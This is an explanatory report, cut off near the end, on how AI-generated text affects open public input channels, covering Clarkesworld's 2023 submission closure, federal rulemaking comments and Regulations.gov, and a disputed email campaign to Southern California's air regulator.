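# AI-generated text and the closing of open public input

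## Open channels and what changes when text costs almost nothing

Many institutions run open channels, through which almost anyone may submit text that somebody has undertaken to read. US agencies take public comments on proposed rules, software projects keep inboxes for reports of security flaws, and preprint servers, journals and online forums accept papers and posts from strangers. These channels have always depended on writing being slow enough for readers to keep up. Since late 2022, large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have made it possible to produce a passable page in seconds for almost nothing, while a careful reading still takes time. Some open channels have since closed, added restrictions, or started to give less weight to what comes in, and any of these changes counts as a retreat here. Whether a retreat was caused by generated text, meaning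 text that a language model wrote wholly or mostly, needs checking case by case.

### Clarkesworld

One of the earliest cases is Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine that Neil Clarke started with two colleagues in 2006. It considers stories from both published and unpublished writers. At the beginning of 2023 it paid 12 cents a word and received about 1,100 stories in a typical month, according to a New York Times interview quoted in Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* (2023).

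A small share of those stories had been dishonest for years. *A Concerning Trend* (Clarke, 2023) describes a trickle of plagiarism that began early in the pandemic. People put their own names on old stories, and later used software to swap the words around. One submission from 2021 was a garbled version of a story from 1956. Clarke also graphed the magazine's monthly bans, which rose sharply after ChatGPT came out. A reader quoted in Marginal Revolution's *One path for science fiction submissions?* (2023) estimated the graph's values at fewer than 20 in every month up to October 2022, 50 in December, about 115 in January and nearly 350 by the middle of February. These are counts of bans, as the magazine pointed out in a message that Gizmodo (2023) reproduced, though the reader took them for submissions. Most of the bans before late 2022 were for plagiarism.

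More than 50 submissions arrived before noon on 20 February 2023, and Clarke closed the form. In a WDIY radio interview, *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories* (2023), he put the month's total at 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones. Seven hundred in a little under 20 days is close to the magazine's normal pace, so the excess was almost entirely generated. The combined 1,200 stories were only slightly more than the staff read in an ordinary month, but Clarke acted on the trend, expecting double the usual number by the end of February. He told Kotaku (2023) that he decided "in the spur of the moment", since he could either chase spam all day or close the form and attend to the real submissions.

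*Clarkesworld* reopened to submissions in March 2023. In October 2026, the writers' directory Duotrope listed it as open to fiction and paying 14 cents a word. According to the listing, the magazine allowed no AI use, and authors had to wait seven days after a reply before submitting again. The magazine turned twenty that month and had published 241 issues (Liptak, 2026, *How Clarkesworld Magazine has endured for two decades*).

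Clarke (2026), in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, reported 14,805 submissions for 2025, or 1,233 a month, about 130 a month more than in 2024. The total excludes generated stories that led to bans but includes stories he only suspected of machine help or machine translation. Those suspected stories also increased by about 130 a month, so the number of stories that people wrote unaided apparently hardly changed.

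The magazine changed how it sorts submissions. In an earlier post on the same blog, from May 2025, Clarke explains that software he wrote checks each story on arrival and diverts suspicious ones to a separate queue. Only he reads that queue, not the "slush readers" who take the first look at other unsolicited work. He bans people only when he is certain; if he is 99% sure, he rejects the story and flags the author. When the software has misjudged a story, he moves it back, and the magazine has published some of these. The mistake delays the story by anything from a few hours to a couple of weeks. Clarke says he did not build this triage system to save time. He calls it a "pressure valve" that keeps the daily reading going, and credits it with getting the magazine through surges much worse than the one that made it close submissions.

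This takes a substantial amount of extra work from Clarke. The magazine has also had to suspend the short submission windows it used to hold in other languages. Only writers hoping to submit in those languages would notice that it has become less open.

It is unclear whether the arrangement will last, as Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* also concluded. In 2023 Clarke said that the machine-written stories were worse than most of what he had seen in 17 years and were never in danger of being published. Magazine editors can no longer count on generated stories being too weak to publish. Lesley Conner, editor-in-chief of Apex Magazine, wrote in *Reality, Exhaustion, and AI* in October 2026 that several publishers had recently admitted to running a generated story, or nearly running one, and that Apex had run one in its previous issue. She felt obliged to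 treat every author as a suspect and wondered, for the first time in 15 years, whether editing was worth it.

### Effort as a filter

Before 2022, magazines rarely needed a defence against people who did not care, because the days or weeks it takes to write a story kept most of them away. Detailed comments on regulations and reports of software flaws also took time to write, which was some evidence that the sender cared about the matter or knew something about it.

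Economists call this a costly signal, and the idea goes back to Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, so hiring is somewhat risky. The employer can see other attributes, some fixed, such as age, and some that the applicant can change by spending money or effort, such as education. Spence called only the changeable ones signals. A diploma can be informative even if the schooling taught nothing useful, as long as capable people need less money or effort to get one than less capable people do.

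Spence's numerical example shows why that proviso matters. Some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches level *y\** and 1 to everyone else. Reaching *y\** then raises any worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers won't do it if *y\** is above 1, because it would cost them more than they gain. The more productive workers will do it as long as *y\** is below 2, because their cost is only half as much. Any *y\** between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly.

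Dividing both costs by 100 gives a crude picture of what a language model does to writing. Everyone then clears a bar set between 1 and 2, so it no longer separates the two groups. In the algebra, employers can fix this by setting the bar 100 times higher, but readers of text mostly can't, because longer and more elaborate submissions would take up more of their own time. Even this picture is arguably too optimistic, since it preserves the proportional gap between the groups. If someone with nothing to say can generate a fluent page as easily as an expert can, no bar of any height will separate them.

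The best measurements come from job applications. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, a freelance marketplace that gave some of its workers a tool that writes cover letters. Workers with access sent letters that matched the job posts more closely. But the correlation between a well-matched letter and a callback fell by 52% as soon as the tool arrived, and by more among experienced employers. Employers relied more on applicants' work histories instead. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin, 2025) used data from the same site to simulate the extreme case in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed a market like this, but the shift towards work histories is still worrying for open channels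 because newcomers don't have them.

The effort of writing had helped editors tell good submissions from bad and had limited how many they received. At Clarkesworld in 2023, the only problem was the number of submissions, since Clarke found it simple to reject the generated stories one by one. At Apex in 2026, the editors could not reliably tell which stories were generated, and they learned of their mistake too late. Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, noted a similar possibility in hiring, where an employer may not discover a worker's ability for some time after taking them on.

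### The cost of reading

Suppose a team receives 100 reports a week, 15 of them useful, and takes 30 minutes to read each one carefully. The team spends 50 hours a week reading, or 3.3 hours for each useful report. The table shows what happens when the number of reports triples. In the last column, the team still has only 50 hours and reads reports in order of arrival.

| Reports a week | Useful reports | Hours to read everything | Hours per useful report | Useful reports found in 50 hours |
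|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 50 | 3.3 | 15 |
| 300 | 15 | 150 | 10 | 5 |
| 300 | 45 | 150 | 3.3 | 15 |

If the extra 200 reports are all worthless, each useful one takes three times as long to find, which is the familiar complaint about spam. If the number of useful reports also triples, each one again takes 3.3 hours to find, and the channel is in a sense better than before. But reading everything still takes 150 hours. A team with 50 hours finds the same 15 useful reports as before and leaves the other 30 useful ones unread, though the people who sent them did nothing wrong.

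Triage can cut the reading time considerably. A five-minute glance at all 300 reports takes 25 hours. If the glance picked out the 45 useful ones without error, reading those properly would take another 22.5 hours, and the team would finish the week with time to spare. But a text gets past a five-minute glance by looking competent, and slop is generated text that looks competent but is worthless or false. If half of the 255 useless reports get through, the week's reading rises to about 111 hours.

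### Five problems, and the possible responses

People who complain about AI and open channels often conflate several problems. One is volume, which would be a problem even if every sender were honest. Another is false identity, where one person poses as a thousand or sends messages in the names of real people who never agreed to them. Even if these messages are few and accurate, the reader will be wrong about how many people hold the view. A third is false content. A single convincing report of a flaw that does not exist can take an expert an afternoon to check.

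A channel can also receive more sound submissions than anyone can process, as the maintainers of the data-transfer program curl have found with reports of security flaws. Bans don't help here, because the submitters have done nothing wrong. Even without a flood of submissions, a channel can decline because people who used to contribute ask a chatbot instead, as users of the programming site Stack Overflow have done.

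Clarkesworld received too many generated stories, and they came with a false declaration, since its submission form requires authors to state that they did not use AI. Unlike most institutions, the magazine could reject all of them and lose nothing by its own standards, because it does not want generated stories of any quality, just as it does not want mysteries or romances (the comparison is Clarke's). A security team can't reject every generated report, because one may describe a real flaw.

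The possible responses are few:

- Close the channel, for a time or for good.
- Limit when or how often people may submit.
- Verify that senders are who they claim to be.
- Charge a fee or a deposit.
- Remove the rewards that attract careless senders.
- Require senders to disclose their use of a language model.
- Sort submissions by machine before a person reads them.
- Share the reading among more people.

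Several of these are barriers, meaning rules or costs that limit who may submit, how often or what. In 2023 Clarke discussed similar measures, including submission windows, invitations to known authors only, blocks on services that mask a sender's location, and bans on whole regions, and worried that they would burden new and international authors. He also rejected fees, which Black Gate quotes him as saying would sacrifice too many legitimate authors. Limiting the time for submissions doesn't necessarily limit their number. The staff described in Uncanny Magazine's *The Uncanny Valley* faced 2,800 stories from a two-week window. An editor at the magazine Strange Horizons prefers to trust writers and accept that some cheaters will get through.

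### What would show that generated text caused a retreat

When an institution restricts public input after a surge of AI-generated text, the restriction may still have other causes. Four kinds of evidence are relevant to judging why it happened: timing, comparison with similar channels, the institution's stated reasons, and other possible explanations. Clarkesworld is a good test case because events there are unusually well documented.

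The rise in bans closely followed ChatGPT's release. Bans ran below 20 a month until then, more than doubled from December to January, and roughly tripled in the first half of February. The closure came on the day of a spike. Outsiders cannot check the count, which weakens this evidence, because Clarke keeps his methods for identifying generated stories secret, for understandable reasons.

Comparing magazines is of limited help. The other editors Clarke consulted had seen the same thing, with prominent, always-open magazines hit much harder than those with limited submission windows or lower pay. Strange Horizons, which was not open to general fiction at the time, reported no big spike, so it is not a useful contrast. The ideal comparison would be a magazine with the same pay and equally open submissions that did not receive the generated stories, but there may not have been one.

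Clarke probably wasn't using AI-generated submissions as an excuse to close. He announced from the start that the magazine would reopen, reopened it the following month, and took on the extra reading himself. Stated reasons still deserve some suspicion in general, because an institution that was already tired of dealing with the public could blame a flood of AI-generated text.

Money is the most serious of the rival causes. Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023) quotes Clarke blaming "side hustle" promoters from outside the science fiction community, and he told WDIY that they circulated lists of magazines to try. Without payment there would probably have been far fewer generated stories. But Clarkesworld was already paying when Newser's *Sci-Fi Publisher Overwhelmed With AI Submissions* puts plagiarism at about ten cases a month. Payment supplied the motive, but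 hundreds of people who would never have typed out a story acted on it only once they could generate one with little effort. Still, generated text closed the magazine to submissions only once. When larger surges came later, Clarke had a separate queue ready and the submission form stayed open.

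## Comments on US federal regulations

A magazine can reject every generated story, but a US agency proposing a rule has much less freedom. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute behind most federal rulemaking, generally requires the agency to ask for comments and address the points people raise. An agency that receives a very large number of comments therefore can't simply stop taking them. It can read them less carefully, give them less weight, use software to read them, or find a legal ground for not asking for comments in the first place.

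### How notice and comment works

*Tax Regulations* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes how regulations are made. A federal agency first publishes a notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The public then has time to comment, usually through Regulations.gov. The median comment period was 61.5 days for ten tax proposals that GAO picked at random. The agency then issues a final rule with its response to the comments, and must publish the rule at least 30 days before it takes effect.

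The APA requires agencies to consider the relevant material in comments, but not to change anything in response. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency failed to respond to significant comments. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026), written by two former federal officials who read and answered comments, points out that the APA doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. If one hydrologist shows that an agency used the wrong river data, the agency has to answer, even if nobody else noticed. But it can write a single sentence in reply to a hundred thousand people who say only that they hate the rule.

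This makes sense if the purpose of commenting is to supply facts and arguments. People choose whether to comment, so counting commenters would be a poor way to measure public opinion. An agency's power to make the rule comes from Congress, and a judge reviewing the rule will ask whether the agency's reasons are sound.

Agencies seem to use the comments they receive. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, gathered 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, and used language models to match the comments to passages in the rules. Agencies directly adopted the wording of 10.8% of the matched comments when they rewrote a provision, and 26% when they added one. Shared wording doesn't prove that a comment caused a change, but at these rates commenting seems to be more than a formality. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of 40 dockets, however, excludes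 mass campaigns because earlier research found that they had little measurable influence on final rules.

### Form letters and reworded letters

Advocacy groups have long given supporters a template letter to sign and send. These campaigns can fill a docket, but software can group most of the copies. Spangher and colleagues used a common technique called MinHash, which breaks each comment into overlapping runs of, say, three consecutive words. The similarity of two comments is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in the two together.

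Comparing millions of comments pair by pair would take too long, so the software turns each run of text into an apparently random number and keeps only the lowest number for each comment. The chance that two comments have the same lowest number equals their similarity. The software repeats this with many ways of generating the numbers, and the share of times the lowest numbers match gives a good estimate of that similarity.

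A 200-word form letter has 198 three-word runs. If a supporter adds a 20-word sentence at the end, the new version has 218 runs, 198 of them shared with the original. The similarity is 198/218, or 0.91, and the software groups the two letters together. If a language model instead rewrites the letter at the same length and only six of the original runs survive, the two versions have 390 distinct runs between them, and the similarity drops to 6/390, or less than 0.02. The software then treats the letters as unrelated, even though they make the same argument.

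Staff can review comments much faster when most are copies of a few templates. Suppose 45,000 comments arrive and each takes two minutes to read. If 95% are copies of ten templates, staff have about 2,260 different texts to read, which takes 75 hours. If every comment has its own wording, they need 1,500 hours, or about 37 weeks of full-time work for one person. Most of that time may yield nothing, because staff can't tell whether a comment adds anything new until they have read it.

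Officials at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) described the same problem to GAO, saying that AI writes a different comment for each person even when they are all making the same point. The officials also said they must consider and address unique comments whether or not AI generated them.

### The 2017 net neutrality docket

The best-known flood of comments on a federal regulation was produced without language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. It received about 22 million comments. In 2021 the New York Attorney General reported that a campaign funded by the broadband industry, which wanted the repeal, had produced over 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people who had never agreed. A college student who opposed the repeal had sent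 over 7 million more under invented names. Together, the campaign and the student accounted for at least 70% of the comments.

The FCC repealed the rules that December. Unusually, its responses cited individual comments by identification number, and an earlier researcher had recovered about 1,200 matches between comments and responses. Spangher and colleagues, who used that work as a check, found roughly nine times as many additional matches in which the FCC had answered a comment without citing it. Even so, the FCC engaged with the substance of only a tiny fraction of the comments it received, roughly as one would expect when most of a docket consists of copies and fakes.

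According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the fake comments of 2017 came to light only because so many were alike. A language model can word each comment differently, which removes that clue. The center also describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers sent some 35,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, half written by people and half by GPT-3, an early language model. The results suggested that the legislators could not tell which were which, and GPT-3 wrote far less well than the models now available to anyone with a phone.

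In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued advice on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. According to GAO's summary, ACUS suggested that agencies use software to find duplicates and flag computer-generated comments. It also suggested that they consider posting a single example of identical comments or, if they had the resources, report how many identical comments they had received.

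In its 2021 advice, the Administrative Conference of the United States defined a computer-generated comment as one where an algorithm replaces the human both in writing the text and in dealing with the agency. This definition covers a program that files millions of comments by itself, but not a person who pastes three paragraphs from a chatbot into the form. Using a chatbot this way is now so easy that the advice looks dated.

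### The digital asset rule

GAO's audit of tax rulemaking, published in July 2026, gives the most detailed official account of AI-generated comments. In August 2023, the Treasury and its tax agency, the IRS, proposed a rule on digital asset transactions, such as sales of cryptocurrency. Regulations.gov lists 44,821 comments on it. Some commenters said they had used AI, which GAO confirmed by checking the docket. Others complained that people had "spammed" the agency with AI-written submissions and that their own concerns would be harder to hear.

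Nobody knows how many of the 44,821 comments were AI-generated. IRS officials said in January 2026 that they had no way to identify comments written with the help of AI. The agency's handbook on writing regulations doesn't discuss AI or mass mail campaigns, and officials have no numerical threshold for what counts as a mass campaign.

The officials told GAO that AI had increased their workload and the number of comments. But they said the volume had not substantially altered the timetable, because they had enough staff at the time. The final rule came out in two parts, in July and December 2024.

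For comparison, a proposal on tax credits for clean hydrogen, published in December 2023, drew 29,989 comments, and interest groups gave their members templates for commenting. The Treasury and the IRS finalized that rule in January 2025, about 13 months after proposing it. The two parts of the digital asset rule took 11 and 16 months. Two rules on different subjects are limited evidence, but these timelines show no sign that generated text brought rulemaking to a halt.

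The IRS owns software that finds duplicates and near-duplicates. It bought the software for litigation and has used it on comments for only about five proposed regulations, including the digital asset rule, where GAO found that it helped. Officials sometimes consider it slower than sorting by hand, since they have to upload the comments and set up accounts first. That is plausible when a proposal receives few comments. Of the ten proposals that GAO sampled, half received 11 comments or fewer, including one that received none, and the most any received was 11,050.

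GAO recommended that the IRS adopt policies for identifying, documenting and handling mass comments, including those written with AI. The Treasury disagreed, replying that its existing guidelines reflected extensive experience with mass comments and were intentionally non-prescriptive. GAO answered that the IRS manual gives no specific guidance on the subject.

The Treasury is partly right, since the IRS would have to consider a unique comment regardless of any policy on AI. But having had enough staff in 2024 is little evidence that there would be enough for a docket several times larger, and a policy could at least specify in advance who sorts the comments and with what software.

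### How many comments are generated

The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* presents a direct measurement. The think tank put every comment from two recent FCC proceedings through Pangram, a detector. One proceeding, on the move to all-internet telephone networks, had 61 comments, and the other, on rules for space services, had 83. Pangram classified 131 of the 144 as fully human and only two as fully generated. The other 11 showed some sign of AI. (Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote the institute's post about all this, from prompts by its president, Scott Wallsten.)

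One of the 11 came from Embratel TVSAT, a satellite operator. Pangram scores a document in overlapping passages. The first seven passages of this filing, which covered the company's background and main positions, scored 4% or less. Most of the later passages, on matters such as satellite spacing and orbital data reporting, scored above 50%. The institute thinks lawyers wrote the core themselves and used a model for the more routine parts; if so, the filing is about as worrying as a lawyer reusing an old brief.

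These dockets are small, and most commenters are companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations. The institute says that a flood is more likely in proceedings where volume can simulate grassroots support, and that Pangram can miss generated text or flag text that somebody only edited with AI. The institute's result is compatible with the IRS's experience, because a cryptocurrency rule with tens of thousands of commenters attracts a very different group. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that recent energy projects and environmental rules had also attracted high volumes of comments, often written with AI.

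Much larger datasets exist, but they count comments regardless of who or what wrote them. Marcum and Paine analysed 19.77 million published comments on 62,432 rulemaking dockets, nearly all from the years since Regulations.gov launched.

| Period | Average published comments a year |
|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | 46,000 |
| 2008–2015 | 279,000 |
| 2016–2025 | 1,520,000 |

The sixfold rise between the first two periods happened years before ChatGPT. The next rise was proportionally slightly smaller, although an average over 2016–2025 would hide any jump in the last few years. A small number of dockets with organised campaigns account for much of the growth, and Marcum and Paine find that such dockets are becoming more common. These dockets may well contain more generated text each year, but campaigners easily mobilised people without it.

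Spangher and colleagues gave language models proposed rules and asked how the rules should change. Only 18–30% of the models' feedback matched points that human commenters had made. The feedback tended to be general, with fewer citations and less detail drawn from experience. For most of the models, it also agreed most often with government commenters and least often with labour unions, and instructing a model to take on a persona did not correct this. People who give a chatbot their own facts will presumably get better comments than these tests suggest, but those who ask it for an opinion may end up submitting one they don't hold.

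However, AI help may most benefit the people who found commenting hardest. In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) had participants in a survey experiment draft comments with and without a language model, and found that the model made writing significantly easier. They suggest that models could help people navigate dense policy documents, but warn that the tools may widen existing inequalities.

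### The comment count on Regulations.gov

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Will ChatGPT Break Notice and Comment for Regulations?* argued early on that the safeguards on Regulations.gov would suffice even if the supply of generated comments became virtually unlimited. In 2026, it turned out that anyone could raise a docket's comment count by several hundred thousand by entering a number in a box.

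*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes how a commenter could inflate a docket's comment count. People who uploaded an attachment could indicate on the form that it represented several people or organisations and enter how many, from 1 to 999,999. The website then added that number to the docket's total. Marcum and Haddad tried this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, and the count went from 310 to over a million by the next day.

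Reporters had been relying on the total number of comments received when they wrote that a proposal from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to change the rules for federal grants had drawn 500,000 comments. The site showed 496,606 comments received but only 164,654 posted. The posted comments were about a third of the number reported, though still a remarkable number for a rule about grants.

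The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September 2026 and rewrote the description of the count six days later. It did not change the old totals. When Marcum and Haddad checked in October, an airworthiness directive for a single Airbus model still showed 656,575 comments received and four posted. Such directives usually attract a handful of comments. They couldn't prove that someone had inflated the count, but they couldn't think of another explanation.

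A gap between the number of comments received and the number posted can also have an innocent explanation. The Environmental Protection Agency often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones, much as the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advised. It received 121,798 comments on its rule on protected waters and posted 2,095.

None of this required a language model. The false totals didn't take up much of officials' reading time, since there were no extra comments to read, but they misled people outside the agency, who tend to treat the count as a poll, though legally it isn't one. Until September, a campaign that wanted to impress journalists could inflate the count much more easily than by generating half a million letters.

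### Legislation and new advice

In July 2026, Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced H.R. 9643, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments and adopt public policies on handling both mass and computer-generated comments. OMB would have 240 days to issue guidance, and GAO would have two years to report on how common computer-generated comments are.

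The original text also let agencies post one sample of a mass comment along with the number of copies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), which committee chairman James Comer offered, omits that option but keeps the labels and the human check. Both versions state that the bill does not affect how agencies consider mass comments when making a rule.

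The House Oversight Committee approved the bill, as amended, 24 to 19 on 22 July 2026. According to Legis1, which tracks congressional votes, every yes vote came from a Republican and every no vote from a Democrat. In August, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) still listed that approval as the latest action.

In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Higgins recalls noticing identical comments from false profiles a few years earlier, "before AI", and says that the bill now also takes AI into account. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024) shows that Comer had backed a bill with the same name and purpose two years before.

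The human check would hinder anyone running a program like the student's in 2017. It would do little about reworded letters, because a supporter who pastes in generated text is still a human submitting a comment. It would also do little about campaigns that help real supporters send AI-written messages, such as the one on the platform CiviClick that reached Southern California's air regulator. An agency could label those messages as mass comments if it recognised them as "substantively identical", but they are difficult to recognise.

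Some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have generated, according to the Bloomberg report that Political Wire quotes. Such screening would be a much stronger barrier and legally risky. If a detector discarded a comment containing a significant objection, the agency would have failed to answer it, and the objector could raise that failure in court.

ACUS is revisiting its advice on how agencies should process public comments. Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026) reports that in April ACUS began looking for consultants on six projects, including one on this topic. In October it asked the public for suggestions on the same question.

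### Software that reads the comments

At least seven agencies report using AI tools to analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether a commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their sentiment. The Justice Department's Docketscope looks for duplicates and computer-generated submissions, groups comments by topic and picks out the substantive arguments.

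Agencies delegated the sorting of comments before language models existed. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told a panel that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories (Government Executive, 2026). Language models could also solve the problem of reworded letters, since they can group comments by meaning. The risk is that a model groups a comment containing one new fact with 5,000 that lack it, and no official reads any of them.

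In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently four models sorted 1,260 comments on a proposal about which foods shops must stock to accept food stamps. All four did well at identifying whether a commenter was for or against the proposal, averaging between 93% and 96% agreement with the researchers' hand labels on 150 comments.

The models agreed much less about what the arguments were. Mistral-Medium found 137 themes on average and GPT-5.4 found 237. Lists of themes from a single model overlapped by 13% on average when the researchers reworded its instructions, and lists from different models overlapped by 3%. The comparison used the exact wording of the labels, so synonyms explain some of the disagreement. Giving the models an expert's 17 categories made them agree more, but Najera and colleagues argue that this hid the differences in interpretation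 instead of resolving them.

In a smaller test, one person labelled 40 comments, then revised those labels after seeing the models' labels. The revisions often framed a comment in a way that none of the models had. The test can't show how often an agency would miss something, because it used one annotator and a small sample chosen to include difficult cases.

Models reliably sort supporters from opponents, which has little legal importance, but they are less reliable at identifying the arguments that the agency must answer. A chart showing 80% opposition may be accurate and still leave out an objection that would make the agency lose in court.

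In *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models summarize public comments differently depending on who appears to have written them. They removed identifying details from 182 real comments on environmental rules, then added a name and an occupation. Eight models produced over 106,000 summaries. The summaries preserved less of a comment's meaning and used simpler language when the comment was attributed to a street vendor than when the same comment was attributed to a financial analyst. This held for every model and name tested. Gender had no effect, race had inconsistent effects, and adding spelling and grammar mistakes made almost no difference.

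The experiment was large enough to detect very small effects, so even a consistent difference may be small. Kim and colleagues tested the underlying models because outside researchers have no access to tools such as Docketscope. An agency could reduce the problem by removing names and occupations from comments before summarising them, though an occupation may be relevant, as when a street vendor comments on a street-vending rule.

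The law on agencies' use of AI to read comments is unsettled. Agencies must show reasoned decision-making, and Lee quotes a computer scientist who says it generally isn't possible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. A contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that Congress and the courts designed the procedure with human intelligence in mind, so an agency that relies too heavily on AI might follow the steps but defeat their purpose. The IRS had no AI system for reading comments as of January 2026. Its lawyers said they would first have to assess whether such analysis met the APA's requirements.

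### Rules made without comment

Since early 2025 the executive branch has also reduced opportunities to comment, for reasons unrelated to how many comments arrive or who writes them. The APA lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause", when the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In an April 2025 memorandum, the president told agencies to use this exception when repealing rules they judged plainly unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions. He argued that keeping unlawful rules in force harms the public, and that comments are unnecessary when the law requires a repeal.

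A few weeks earlier, the health department had ended its policy of voluntarily taking comments on rules about grants, benefits and contracts. The APA exempts these rules from notice and comment, but the department had followed the policy since 1971. In ending it, the department cited the cost of the extra procedure and its need for flexibility.

Both decisions removed opportunities to comment that people would otherwise have had, which restricted public input more than anything the IRS did about its 44,821 comments. The timing fits a change of administration better than the spread of chatbots, which had already been widely available for more than two years. The arguments for the decisions do not depend on whether comments are AI-generated, although an official tired of generated comments might welcome either one.

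Tax regulation is moving toward public comment, even though the IRS has had documented trouble with AI-written comments. If generated text were driving agencies to avoid the public, the IRS would be a natural place to look for it. The Treasury and the IRS used notice and comment for all ten of the proposals that GAO sampled, and officials told GAO in February 2026 that they would revise their handbook to say that most tax regulations generally require it. They had noticed more taxpayers suing over regulations in the past ten years, some of whom argued that the agency had not sufficiently addressed public comments, and had begun explaining at greater length how they dealt with comments.

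## The 20,000 emails to Southern California's air regulator

Several recent campaigns have targeted state and local bodies, which also take public comments, instead of federal agencies. The best known was aimed at the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. The district received more than 20,000 emails opposing a plan to phase down gas heaters before its board rejected the plan in June 2025. News reports described the emails as AI-generated, but the company behind them denies using AI, and there is little public evidence that it did. There is better evidence that some of the emails carried the names of people who knew nothing about them.

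### The proposed rules

Gas furnaces and water heaters release nitrogen oxides, which form smog. The district spent nearly two years on two rules meant to push manufacturers towards electric heat pumps. The rules would have required zero-emission models to make up 30% of sales in 2027, 50% in 2029 and 90% by 2036. According to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, manufacturers would have paid $100 for each gas furnace and $50 for each gas water heater sold within the remaining share, and five times as much for each one above it. People could still have bought gas appliances, though probably at a higher price.

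The district expected the rules to prevent about 2,490 premature deaths and 10,200 cases of asthma. On 6 June the board voted 7–5 against them, then 7–4 to consider milder options. In March 2026 it still had no timetable for returning to the subject.

### How the campaign worked

Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces the emails to CiviClick, a Washington, D.C. company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, has taken credit for hiring CiviClick but did not answer questions about who paid. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. The gas company openly took part in the wider opposition to the rules, and in Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California's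 boldest clean-air plan in decades* (2025) it called its outreach a regular part of any rulemaking. Nobody has shown that it paid for the emails.

An advocacy platform is roughly a mailing list attached to a letter-writing form. One of CiviClick's clients said that the company contacts people in its database who seem likely to agree with the client, and that those who respond reach a web page with a draft letter, which they can check and send to the officials under their own names. Software can also vary the wording. CiviClick advertises an AI message generator that it claims makes legislative staff 86% less likely to flag an email as form mail, according to Carolina Political Review's *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement. It backfired* (2025).

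Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, said that the company contacted more than half a million people in the region. Twenty thousand messages would be about one for every 25 people contacted, so the total alone isn't evidence that anyone invented senders. But Klink also said that CiviClick had guaranteed its results and met its targets early in both rounds of outreach. A company that promises a certain number of letters from the public has a reason to be careless about whether each person agreed to send one.

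The Times could not establish how CiviClick had used AI. Clevinger later told the newspaper that CiviClick had used no AI for this campaign. Clevinger repeated the denial to Takemura in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, but confirmed that clients can buy AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is highly sceptical of the denial. The district has not concluded that AI wrote the emails.

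### The district's check

Some of the emails looked odd to the district's staff. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that the agency had written. Several carried different people's names but came from the same CiviClick address. A platform that sends mail for its users might do this routinely, so the shared address is weaker evidence than it seems.

Staff then contacted 172 of the people named as senders. Five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it.

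Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false. Three out of five is 60%, or about 12,000 emails. Even if the five were a random sample of all the senders, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%, or 3,000 to 19,000 emails.

The five chose to reply, so they weren't a random sample. Someone who discovers a forged email may be angry enough to answer, which would make forgery look more common than it was. But a forger might have supplied addresses that nobody reads, which would make it look rarer. The false share of the 172 emails could be anywhere from under 2%, if all 167 people who didn't reply had sent theirs, to almost 99%, if none of them had.

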